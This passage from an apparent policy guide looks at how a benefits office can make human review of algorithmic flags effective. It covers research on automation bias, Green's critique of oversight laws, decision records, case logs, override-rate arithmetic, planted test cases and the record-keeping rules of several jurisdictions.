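Uncertainty is more useful for deciding which cases a person should see. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) found that people tried less hard when the AI's prediction was confident. The best policy automated the confident cases and gave people the uncertain ones along with the prediction. They found that once the confident cases were automated, showing people the prediction added almost nothing. The three score bands described earlier follow the same logic. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) offers a way to use experts' evaluations of past outputs to set the boundary between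 automated and reviewed cases, so that the error rate among automated answers stays below a chosen level. All such methods depend on the earlier calibration checks.

### Second readers, training and targets

If one reviewer catches 70% of wrong flags, adding a second who works independently should raise the share caught to 91%, because an error would get through only if both missed it. If the office lets either reviewer release a claim, the share of faulty claims released by mistake also rises, from 10% to 19%. The cost of mistakes would still fall from €516,000 to €289,000, but the extra reviews, at 15 minutes each, would take another 250 hours.

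Two reviewers who know about each other are rarely independent. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched images for rare targets, either alone or in pairs who worked one after the other. Second inspectors who could see the first inspector's marks searched for significantly less time, while those who couldn't showed no sign of slacking. Pairs found more targets than individuals in both versions, so a second reviewer helps either way, but the office should hide the first reviewer's verdict from the second if it wants two independent reviews.

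Informal second opinions are less promising. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) found that seeing peers' judgements made people follow the AI less, both when it was wrong and when it was right. Their appropriate reliance on it did not change significantly.

Training has a similar limit, as the trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan showed, but what trainers tell people may matter. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which participants classified tissue samples with the help of a biased AI and then without it. A message stressing that the AI could be wrong made them less likely to adopt its bias. The benefits office can tell reviewers that 72 of every 100 flags are wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that training include cases where the system is known to be wrong, and the office can take those from successful appeals.

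The same book-length guide says that reviewers working under a throughput target must be able to override the system without harming their careers. This is a design principle rather than an experimental result, but the arithmetic supports it. Suppose the target is four claims an hour, and a reviewer must write a ten-minute justification whenever she releases a claim but can confirm a suspension with one click. Each override then takes up two-thirds of the 15 minutes available for the next claim. The office can remove this penalty by asking for the same short reason in both cases, and by excluding from the target any case in which she requests documents.

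Staff can overcome some obstacles to overriding a system. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of child-welfare hotline workers in Allegheny County, who were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval. Such a supervisor is presumably easier to persuade than a manager who counts overrides as lost productivity.

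### Green's case against human-oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) argues that laws should not rely on human reviewers. Of the 41 policy documents Green examined, 20 restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise that staff have discretion, and seven demand "meaningful" human input.

Green first argues that people can't do the job these policies assign them. A government adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than staff do, then asks the same staff to spot the algorithm's mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. They tend to override it in the wrong cases. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it, and explanations can increase people's trust in bad advice.

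The second claim is that the policies do harm. Officials who would never let a flawed system run alone become comfortable with it once a person signs the result, and when something goes wrong, that person takes the blame. Police in Detroit arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The police chief blamed the investigation rather than the software, although he had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green replies that the chief and the vendors chose to use it, and that no detective could have made it fit for use.

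Green finds a contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed it anyway. But a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to show judges a score that may never change one.

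Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show by experiment that its staff can oversee it. The agency would then have to publish its justification and evidence and get approval from the public or an elected body.

### Replies to Green

The best evidence against the first claim comes from a field trial. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied child-protection teams in a US county who decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. In a randomly selected share of 4,681 cases, the team could consult an algorithm's score, from 1 to 20, for the child's risk of being removed from home. Hospital admissions for injury were 21% lower among children whose teams had the tool, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

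The workers did not simply follow the scores. Notes from their meetings suggest that the tool freed them from searching through a family's history, so they could ask what had changed since. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the tool also did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but the researchers could not test this directly because letting the algorithm decide was neither legal nor practical.

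The trial had two features that most review arrangements lack. The workers had information that the algorithm lacked, such as the details of the current allegation, and about five of them discussed each case. A benefits reviewer with payslips and 45 minutes has the extra information but not the group discussion, while a reviewer with a score and 15 minutes has neither.

Experienced staff can also resist arbitrary scores. Lee and colleagues worked with a selective US university on 19,545 applications, and randomly varied which of two equally accurate models supplied the score that admissions officers saw. The models put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, but seeing the more favourable score made little difference to an applicant's chances. This is reassuring about the officers' independence, but it doesn't show that the scores were useful, since a score that changes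 no decisions can't improve them. Green makes the same point about *Loomis*.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that oversight reduces risk when the person has the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the case, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job. A reviewer whose screen offers no way to keep a payment going lacks that power. With only 15 minutes, she probably doesn't know enough about the case, and if the work is so dull that anyone's mind would wander, she probably also lacks control over her own actions. Sterz and colleagues would then blame the design of the job rather than human nature.

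Both sides, Green included, accept that a reviewer in those conditions protects nobody. They disagree about how often an organisation can create better conditions. Some newer evidence still favours Green. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* describes a large experiment in which people screened CVs alongside racially biased AI models and could not adequately spot or correct the bias. Much of the research on both sides uses artificial checking tasks rather than real work, a weakness that *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out.

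The child-protection trial shows that "people can't oversee algorithms" is too strong as a general rule. The demand for proof is still justified, because nobody could have known the result without running the trial. Human review can also still create false security, since a reviewer who works well in one county can lend credibility to a nominal review in another.

Green argues that an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that needs frequent overrides. This is right for a model that recommends suspensions, but it goes too far for one that flags claims for staff to review. By that standard, the benefits office should drop its model, because 72% of its flags are wrong. With full reviews, though, the flagged claims cost €40,000 a year instead of €840,000.

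### When to automate openly

If a review can't be made to work, an organisation can stop claiming that a person decides and say that the system does. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically when this gives better decisions. People lose accuracy when they treat information they share with the AI as independent, so a good enough AI outperforms a person assisted by it. If the two see almost the same information, as when a reviewer reads only what is on the screen, the AI only has to be better than the person alone. If the person knows other things, the AI has to be better by a margin.

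Admitting that a decision is automated also protects the person affected better than a nominal review does, because a British organisation that admits this knows it owes her the legal safeguards described earlier.

Appeals can serve this purpose only if people use them, and Green objects that they put the burden on someone who has already suffered the harm. Suppose the benefits office openly suspended all 1,000 flagged claims after a warning letter and spent its 250 hours on appeals. To do as well as it would by fully reviewing a random third, it would have to clear 61% of the wrongly flagged claimants before their payments stopped. If only one in ten appealed, this would cost about €1.3 million, far more than having no model.

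Open automation is therefore wrong for suspensions but suits other steps in the same office. Paying the 19,000 unflagged claims is already automatic, and the office should say so. It could also automate the letter asking for payslips, since a mistaken letter does little harm. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 claimants reply, and a review takes ten minutes with the payslips. Those reviews take 100 hours, which leaves more than 22 minutes for each of the other 400. However, the office must not suspend claimants because they didn't reply, as that would repeat Robodebt's mistake.

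Green sorts decisions by how much individual judgement they need and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm can largely run a decision that needs little judgement. When the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is poor, people should decide alone. In the mixed cases, people should also decide, and should use the algorithm only if tests show that it helps them. Deciding whether two claimants live as a couple needs a lot of judgement, so the office should remove flags about this from the model's output unless the model proves reliable on them.

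Better review can't fix some systems, because the use itself is unjust or because one error does harm that no appeal can repair in time. For the rest, the office can test its reviewers before launch on past flags it knows to be right or wrong. A hundred flags would include about 72 wrong ones. If reviewers caught half of those, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 62%, so the office still wouldn't know whether they beat the 44% break-even point. Testing 400 flags would narrow the range to 44% to 56% and take 100 hours at 15 minutes per review. If the reviewers also released one faulty claim in ten, the break-even point would rise to about 50%, and the office would have no good reason to let the model recommend suspensions.

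## Keeping the record and checking that review still works

A test before launch covers only the reviewers, workload and model version at the time. Staff leave, queues grow, and reviewers who were careful in January may be handling flags without checking them properly by June. To notice this, the benefits office needs a decision record, which it writes before using the model and rarely changes, and a case log, which it adds to whenever it settles a claim.

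### A completed decision record

Suppose the head of claims has approved the extra 500 hours of review, so staff can examine every flag in full. The finished record might look like this.

| Entry | Benefits office, version 1 |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to suspend payment on a claim that the model has flagged |
| Decision-maker | Claims reviewer. Payment continues until she has decided |
| Threshold owner | Head of claims, who also owns the time limits and the default for unread claims |
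| Permitted use of the output | The score may recommend asking for payslips on claims from people in paid work. It may not suspend a payment or recommend suspension. The office may pay unflagged claims unread |
| Evidence and expiry | Last year's 1,000 flags, of which 28% were correct, and 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged claims, of which six were faulty. Expires on 30 June 2027, or earlier if the model, the benefit rules or the data sources change |
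| Error costs | €2,000 for a wrongful suspension and €3,000 for a missed faulty claim. The chief executive set both after hearing from claimants and appeals staff |
| Remedy | The appeals officer restores payment the same day. The office pays arrears, bank charges and late fees, and the data manager looks for other claims with the same fault |
| Stop authority | Duty manager, immediately and without asking anyone |
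| Review date | 31 March 2027, by the head of claims |

The claimant with the late wages can now find out where she stands: her payments continue until a reviewer has decided her case.

The evidence entry is the easiest to fill in badly. "The model is 95.8% accurate" would be true in this office but useless, since a model that flagged nothing would be more accurate. The entry needs figures relevant to the permitted use, taken from the office's own claims.

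Everyone named in the record should sign it, because a duty manager who first learns in a crisis that she can halt suspensions will probably ask somebody's permission. The office should also keep every old version. Someone who examines a February suspension in November will need the threshold and costs that applied in February.

### What goes in the case log

Here is how a reviewer's entry for the same claimant might look.

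| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output and version | Score 30%, "ask for payslips", model 3.2, decision record version 1 |
| Time shown | File opened 10:02, score shown 10:11, decision entered 10:47 |
| Other material consulted | Wage records for February to April, March payslip, call to the employer |
| First judgement | "One month missing, probably reported late. The March payslip would settle it." |
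| Final decision | Keep paying |
| Reason | "March payslip matches the wages she declared." |
| Name | The reviewer's name and post |

Software can fill in the output, the versions, the times and the files opened. The reviewer has to type only her first judgement, her reason and a note of any phone calls. If that takes a minute per claim, 1,000 flags a year will take about 17 hours and cost the office roughly €900.

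The software should save the first judgement before it displays the score, because otherwise a busy reviewer will fill in both fields at the end. Keeping the first judgement separate from the final decision also exposes mistakes that would not show up in a log of only the reviewers' own assessments, such as when the trainee doctors categorised breast images correctly but still changed the patient's management to follow the AI.

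The office adds the result later if an appeal or a recheck establishes whether the decision was right. The office also needs to log the claims that nobody read. For each of the 19,000 unflagged claims, the software can record the score, the model version and "paid unread", and name the head of claims as responsible for that default. Without those entries, the log would cover only 5% of the year's decisions and omit the 120 faulty claims that the office paid.

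In its August 2026 draft rules, the Colorado Department of Law proposed a similar list for the human reviews that people can request after an adverse decision. Deployers would have had to keep the reviewer's identity, authority and training, the times of the review, the evidence available to the reviewer, the decision and a written justification. But a reviewer can have a payslip available and never open it, so a record of the available evidence doesn't show what she considered. In a comment on the later October draft, published by Contestability, Kerry Thornhill asks for records, made at the time, of what the decision-maker actually considered. Deployers can use software to prove that nobody opened a document, but not that someone read it.

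### What the law requires organisations to keep

Organisations' own descriptions of their reviews are a poor substitute for a log. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked the outputs, 67% reported significant checking and only 2% reported no oversight. The employers in the ICO's hiring study also believed their managers were making the decisions.

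Four sets of rules require some kind of record, but they differ in what an organisation has to keep.

| Rules | Who they bind | What they require |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Deployers of high-risk systems | Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months |
| Colorado's act | Deployers whose systems materially influence important decisions | Keep records that demonstrate compliance for at least three years after each decision |
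| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Central government departments and arm's-length bodies | Publish a description of each tool |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal departments | Publish an impact assessment before launch and document the system's decisions |

Under the EU's AI Act, developers must build high-risk systems to record events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database. Those logs must identify the people who verified each match. In hiring or benefits, a system's automatic log might contain every score and nothing about the reviewer. The six-month minimum is also short. A claimant who appealed in the seventh month could find that the office had already deleted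 the log, and the Dutch authorities had to reconstruct some cases more than ten years old.

The Colorado General Assembly gives version identifiers, changelogs and documentation of measures to reduce risk as examples of what a deployer might keep. Developers must also keep records for three years, but their period starts when they create the record. If a developer writes the changelog for model 3.2 in January 2027, it may delete the changelog in January 2030. A deployer still using that version in December 2029 must keep records of that month's decisions until the end of 2032. The deployer should therefore ask for a copy of the changelog when each version arrives.

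Colorado's duty to keep records also has a gap, because an employer that believes it can rebut the presumption of influence may conclude that it needn't keep any, even though its rebuttal depends on them.

The law firm Davis Polk notes that the act left out the risk-management programmes and impact assessments its predecessor would have required. A deployer in Colorado therefore doesn't have to write anything like a decision record before launch. Canada requires something close to one. Its directive, which took effect in 2019, sorts systems into four levels by likely impact and requires a person to make the final decision at the top two.

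The British standard is also mainly about the system rather than individual cases. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly, including tools that leave the decision to a person. Publication has been mandatory since 2024. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 entries in January 2025, while the ICO reports more than 100 by November 2025, including tools that score Universal Credit claims for risk. Nobody can calculate a compliance rate from these counts without a full list of the tools in use.

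Canada has had a similar problem. In 2024, researchers led by Joanna Redden counted 303 automated tools in the federal government, when the public register held 18 impact assessments. The directive requiring these assessments did not apply to all of the tools, since some were older than the directive and others didn't affect decisions about people. The gap therefore overstates non-compliance, but it is too wide to dismiss.

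None of these rules alone covers everything in the benefits office's log. The office should keep full entries for at least three years, and longer if people can still appeal or sue. After that it can delete the names and keep the statistics, because European and British data protection law does not let organisations hold personal data longer than they need it.

### Reading the override rate

The system is not permitted to recommend a suspension, so the office counts a flag as overridden when the reviewer finds the claim sound and keeps paying it.

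Of the year's 1,000 flags, 720 are wrong. If reviewers override 50 flags, they agree with the model 95% of the time but catch at most 50 of the 720 errors, or 7%. They need to catch at least 44% for the office to do better than it would without the model.

If only 50 of a different model's 1,000 flags were wrong, the same 50 overrides could mean that reviewers had caught every error. An override rate therefore means little until the office compares it with the model's error rate. The office has to get that error rate from claims that someone has checked against documents, not from the reviewers' own decisions.

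For this office, the lowest acceptable number of overrides follows from the break-even formula. If reviewers catch a share d of the 720 wrong flags and mistakenly release a share m of the 280 faulty claims, then:

overrides = 720 × d + 280 × m

At break-even, d is 44.4% + 58.3% × m, which gives:

overrides = 320 + 700 × m

Since m can't be negative, fewer than 320 overrides per 1,000 flags always means that the office would be better off without the model.

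Having more than 320 overrides doesn't prove that the review works. With 500 overrides, reviewers might have caught 69% of the wrong flags and released no faulty claims, or caught only 31% and released all 280 faulty claims. Both cases would look the same in the log, so the office has to look at the decisions themselves.

### Review times

The office needs to know how review time was spread across claims, which an average doesn't show. An average of 15 minutes per flag could mean that reviewers spent 15 minutes on every claim, or that they spent 45 minutes on 333 claims and none on the other 667.

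The shortest review times are more useful. A manager can measure how long it takes to open and compare a wage record and a payslip. If that takes five minutes, a suspension entered after 40 seconds was not reviewed, regardless of who signed it. A long time is much weaker evidence, because the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else.

The office should also check whether review times vary with the difficulty of the claim. If reviewers spend 12 minutes on a wage mismatch and 12 minutes on deciding whether two people live as a couple, they are probably working to a target. Review times that fall whenever the queue grows are another warning sign.

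### Deciding a sample again

The office can check whether decisions were right by having a second reviewer decide a sample of claims again without seeing the score, the flag or the first decision. It already rechecks five suspended claims a week. If it makes those rechecks blind and adds five released claims a week, after twelve weeks it will have rechecked 60 of each, at a total cost of €4,800.

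Suppose reviewers suspend 400 flagged claims a year and release 600. Of the 60 suspended claims rechecked, 21 were sound (35%), and of the 60 released claims rechecked, two were faulty (3.3%). At those rates, reviewers would suspend 140 sound claims and release 20 faulty ones a year. They would catch 580 of the 720 wrong flags, or 81%.

That is far above 44%, yet more than a third of the people whose payments stopped should have kept them. So many flags are wrong that even a good catch rate leaves many wrongful suspensions. At break-even, reviewers who never released a faulty claim would suspend 680 claims, 400 of them wrongly. The break-even point shows only whether using the model is better than not using it, so the office also needs a limit on the share of suspensions that are wrong.

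A sample of 60 gives only a rough estimate of that share. The 95% interval around 35% runs from 24% to 48%, or about 97 to 190 wrongful suspensions a year. That is precise enough to show a serious problem but not to tell whether a small change in procedure has helped.

The second reviewer can also be wrong. When the two reviewers disagree, a third person should obtain the missing documents and settle the matter. Errors are harder to catch when the reviewers agree, because both may have relied on the same faulty wage record. Each month, the office should therefore ask employers for fresh evidence on a few claims where the reviewers agreed.

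### Planted test cases

A random sample may contain few examples of a particular error. With planted cases, the office chooses the errors and knows the right answers beforehand. Similarly, airport software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. Yin and colleagues proposed planted errors to motivate reviewers, but they can also measure how well reviewers work.

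The office can build these cases from closed claims by changing the names, dates and amounts. They must not affect anyone real:

- The payment system must ignore any decision on them.
- Letters and calls must go to the test team, since a careful reviewer may phone the employer.
- The data manager must exclude them from the office's statistics and from any data used to train the model.

Someone outside the claims team should hold the answers. Reviewers should know that the office plants cases, but not which ones.

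Suppose the office plants 50 wrong flags and reviewers catch 20, or 40%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 54%, so their true catch rate could be above or below the 44% they need.

To find the sample that would settle it, let q be the break-even rate and x the observed rate. The interval excludes q when the number of planted errors, n, satisfies:

n > 1.96² × q × (1 − q) / (q − x)²

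With q at 0.4444 and x at 0.40, n is about 480. At 45 minutes each, those reviews would take 360 hours, nearly half the time needed for a year's real flags. This assumes the observed rate stays at 40%. If the true rate is 40%, the observed rate could still differ by chance, so the office would need about 970 planted errors to have a four-in-five chance of a clear result.

The office needs far fewer planted errors when reviewers are well above the break-even point. If they actually catch 60% of errors, a test with 80 planted errors has about a four-in-five chance of showing that they beat 44%. To show this, they would have to catch at least 45 of the 80. The test takes 60 hours and costs €3,200.

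A small test can therefore confirm that reviewers are doing well, but it can't settle a close case. After a result like 20 out of 50, the office should spend hundreds of hours improving the review rather than finding out whether its reviewers are slightly better or worse than having no model.

The planted set must also include faulty claims that the model flagged correctly. If it contained only wrong flags, a reviewer who released every claim would get a perfect score. The 44% also assumes that reviewers never release a faulty claim, so the office has to measure how often they do.

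Reviewers may recognise planted cases, perhaps because the documents are too tidy, and take more care over them. If the catch rate is much higher on planted cases than in the blind rechecks, the office should trust the rechecks.

### Triggers and who acts on them

The office can attach a table of triggers to its decision record, so that somebody has to respond to a bad result.

| Check | Trigger | Who acts | Action |
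|---|---|---|---|
| Rechecked suspensions | Two out of ten were wrong | Duty manager | Halts new suspensions that day |
| Overrides | Fewer than 80 of a quarter's 250 flags | Duty manager | Halts new suspensions that day |
| Review time | A suspension took under five minutes, or the reviewer opened no documents | Head of claims | Restores payment and gives the claim to another reviewer |
| Planted errors | Reviewers caught fewer than 45 of 80 | Head of claims | Hides the model's recommendations until a new test succeeds |
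| Unflagged claims | Estimated fault rate exceeds 1.3% | Head of claims | Ends unread payments |

As with legal objections, the duty manager should halt new suspensions if the head of claims has not acted on a trigger within five working days.

Every trigger sometimes goes off by chance. If only 5% of suspensions were wrong, a batch of ten would contain two or more errors about 9% of the time. With a new batch every fortnight, the duty manager would halt suspensions unnecessarily about twice a year. If 35% were wrong, she would halt them after 91% of batches. The false alarms are acceptable because a short halt only delays some justified suspensions, whereas a missed problem leaves people without money.

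A new model version can make the override trigger obsolete. Suppose the next version flags 1,000 claims but only 200 of the flags are wrong. Reviewers who made no mistakes would override 50 a quarter, and the trigger, set at 80, would still halt their work. The data manager should recalculate the trigger before installing any update, and the head of claims should approve the new figure.

### Objections to keeping these records

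One objection is that a reviewer's written reason, even a sincere one, may have little to do with why she decided as she did. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed some of them the photograph they had rejected. Participants missed most of the swaps, and many explained why they had preferred a face they had not chosen.

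Recording a first judgement before the score appears makes it harder to invent reasons afterwards, but doesn't prevent it. The office should therefore treat reasons as claims it can check. For example, anyone can check "March payslip matches" by looking at the payslip. For requested reviews, the Colorado Department of Law's August draft similarly required reasons specific to the evidence instead of an account of the system's general logic. Rechecks and planted cases don't depend on the reviewer's reasons.

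Override targets are a more serious danger, because counting overrides makes it tempting to demand them. Suppose the office told its staff to override at least 320 flags per 1,000, and they met the target by picking claims at random without reviewing them. The override rate would look acceptable, but staff would catch 32% of the wrong flags and release 32% of the faulty claims. Their mistakes would cost about €1.25 million, compared with €840,000 if the office ignored the model.

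Colorado's rules add to the temptation because they count disagreement with the output as evidence for the employer. The August draft also treated a full reversal on review as a sign that the review was meaningful. The office should use the override rate only to decide when to investigate. It should not set override targets for individual reviewers, or raise or cut their pay based on overrides.

Staff may also object, correctly, that the log monitors them. Timestamps collected to detect rushed reviews can easily become a measure of productivity, which would make reviewers rush. Staney recalls that the recruitment industry tracked how fast recruiters worked but never how they made decisions. He also cites a JobAssist survey of nearly 5,000 workers. Of those who used several AI systems, 59% said that managing them had become a meaningful part of the job, but only 24% said this work was in their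 job description or performance goals. If speed counts towards staff's goals and careful review doesn't, logging review times will probably make reviews worse.

The figures are usually based on too few cases to judge individuals anyway. If four reviewers share the 80 planted errors, each sees 20. Two equally good reviewers who catch 60% on average could easily score 9 and 15 by chance. The office should therefore report results for the team and write into the decision record that it won't use the log to rank staff. It will still need to ask questions about someone who enters dozens of suspensions in under a minute each, but her manager may have given her no time.

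The log can also protect reviewers. If the office blames one for a wrongful suspension, her entries may show that she had 40 flags to clear that day, or that she asked for payslips and the system closed the claim before they arrived.

Lawyers may advise an organisation to write down as little as possible, because opponents in a lawsuit can obtain its records. Cigna has already handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. Claimants may also see what the office holds about them. According to Crenshaw, Colorado's October draft would have required deployers to hand over a person's final score on request. The Chamber of Commerce objected that people could use disclosed scores to figure out how a fraud model works.

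Records also make it harder for a deployer to claim it didn't know about a violation. This matters in Colorado, where a deployer may get no time to correct knowing or repeated violations. Crenshaw wants "knowing" and "repeated" to cover only systemic or uncorrected failures, because businesses fear penalties for isolated mistakes. But the act's duties concern notices, corrections, reviews and records, so a log entry that reveals a wrongful suspension does not by itself show that the office breached those duties, though it could be evidence in a discrimination case.

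Keeping no records is itself a legal risk. Without them, a deployer can't rebut Colorado's presumption or show that it complies with the GDPR. Under Colorado's August draft, a deployer that couldn't explain how its system had influenced an adverse decision would have broken the disclosure rules for that reason alone. A business in California that didn't keep an output can't accurately answer people who ask about it. People there can also ask how the business will use the output in future decisions, as Zweifel-Keegan notes.

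The legal risk is greatest for an organisation that records a problem and then does nothing. If the benefits office's rechecks showed in March that a third of its suspensions were wrong, and it was still suspending claims in the same way in September, the log would be damaging evidence. If the office had halted suspensions in March, it could use the same log to show that it had acted. It should set its retention periods before any dispute begins, and stop routine deletion as soon as it expects one, because a court may infer from missing entries that the office was hiding something.
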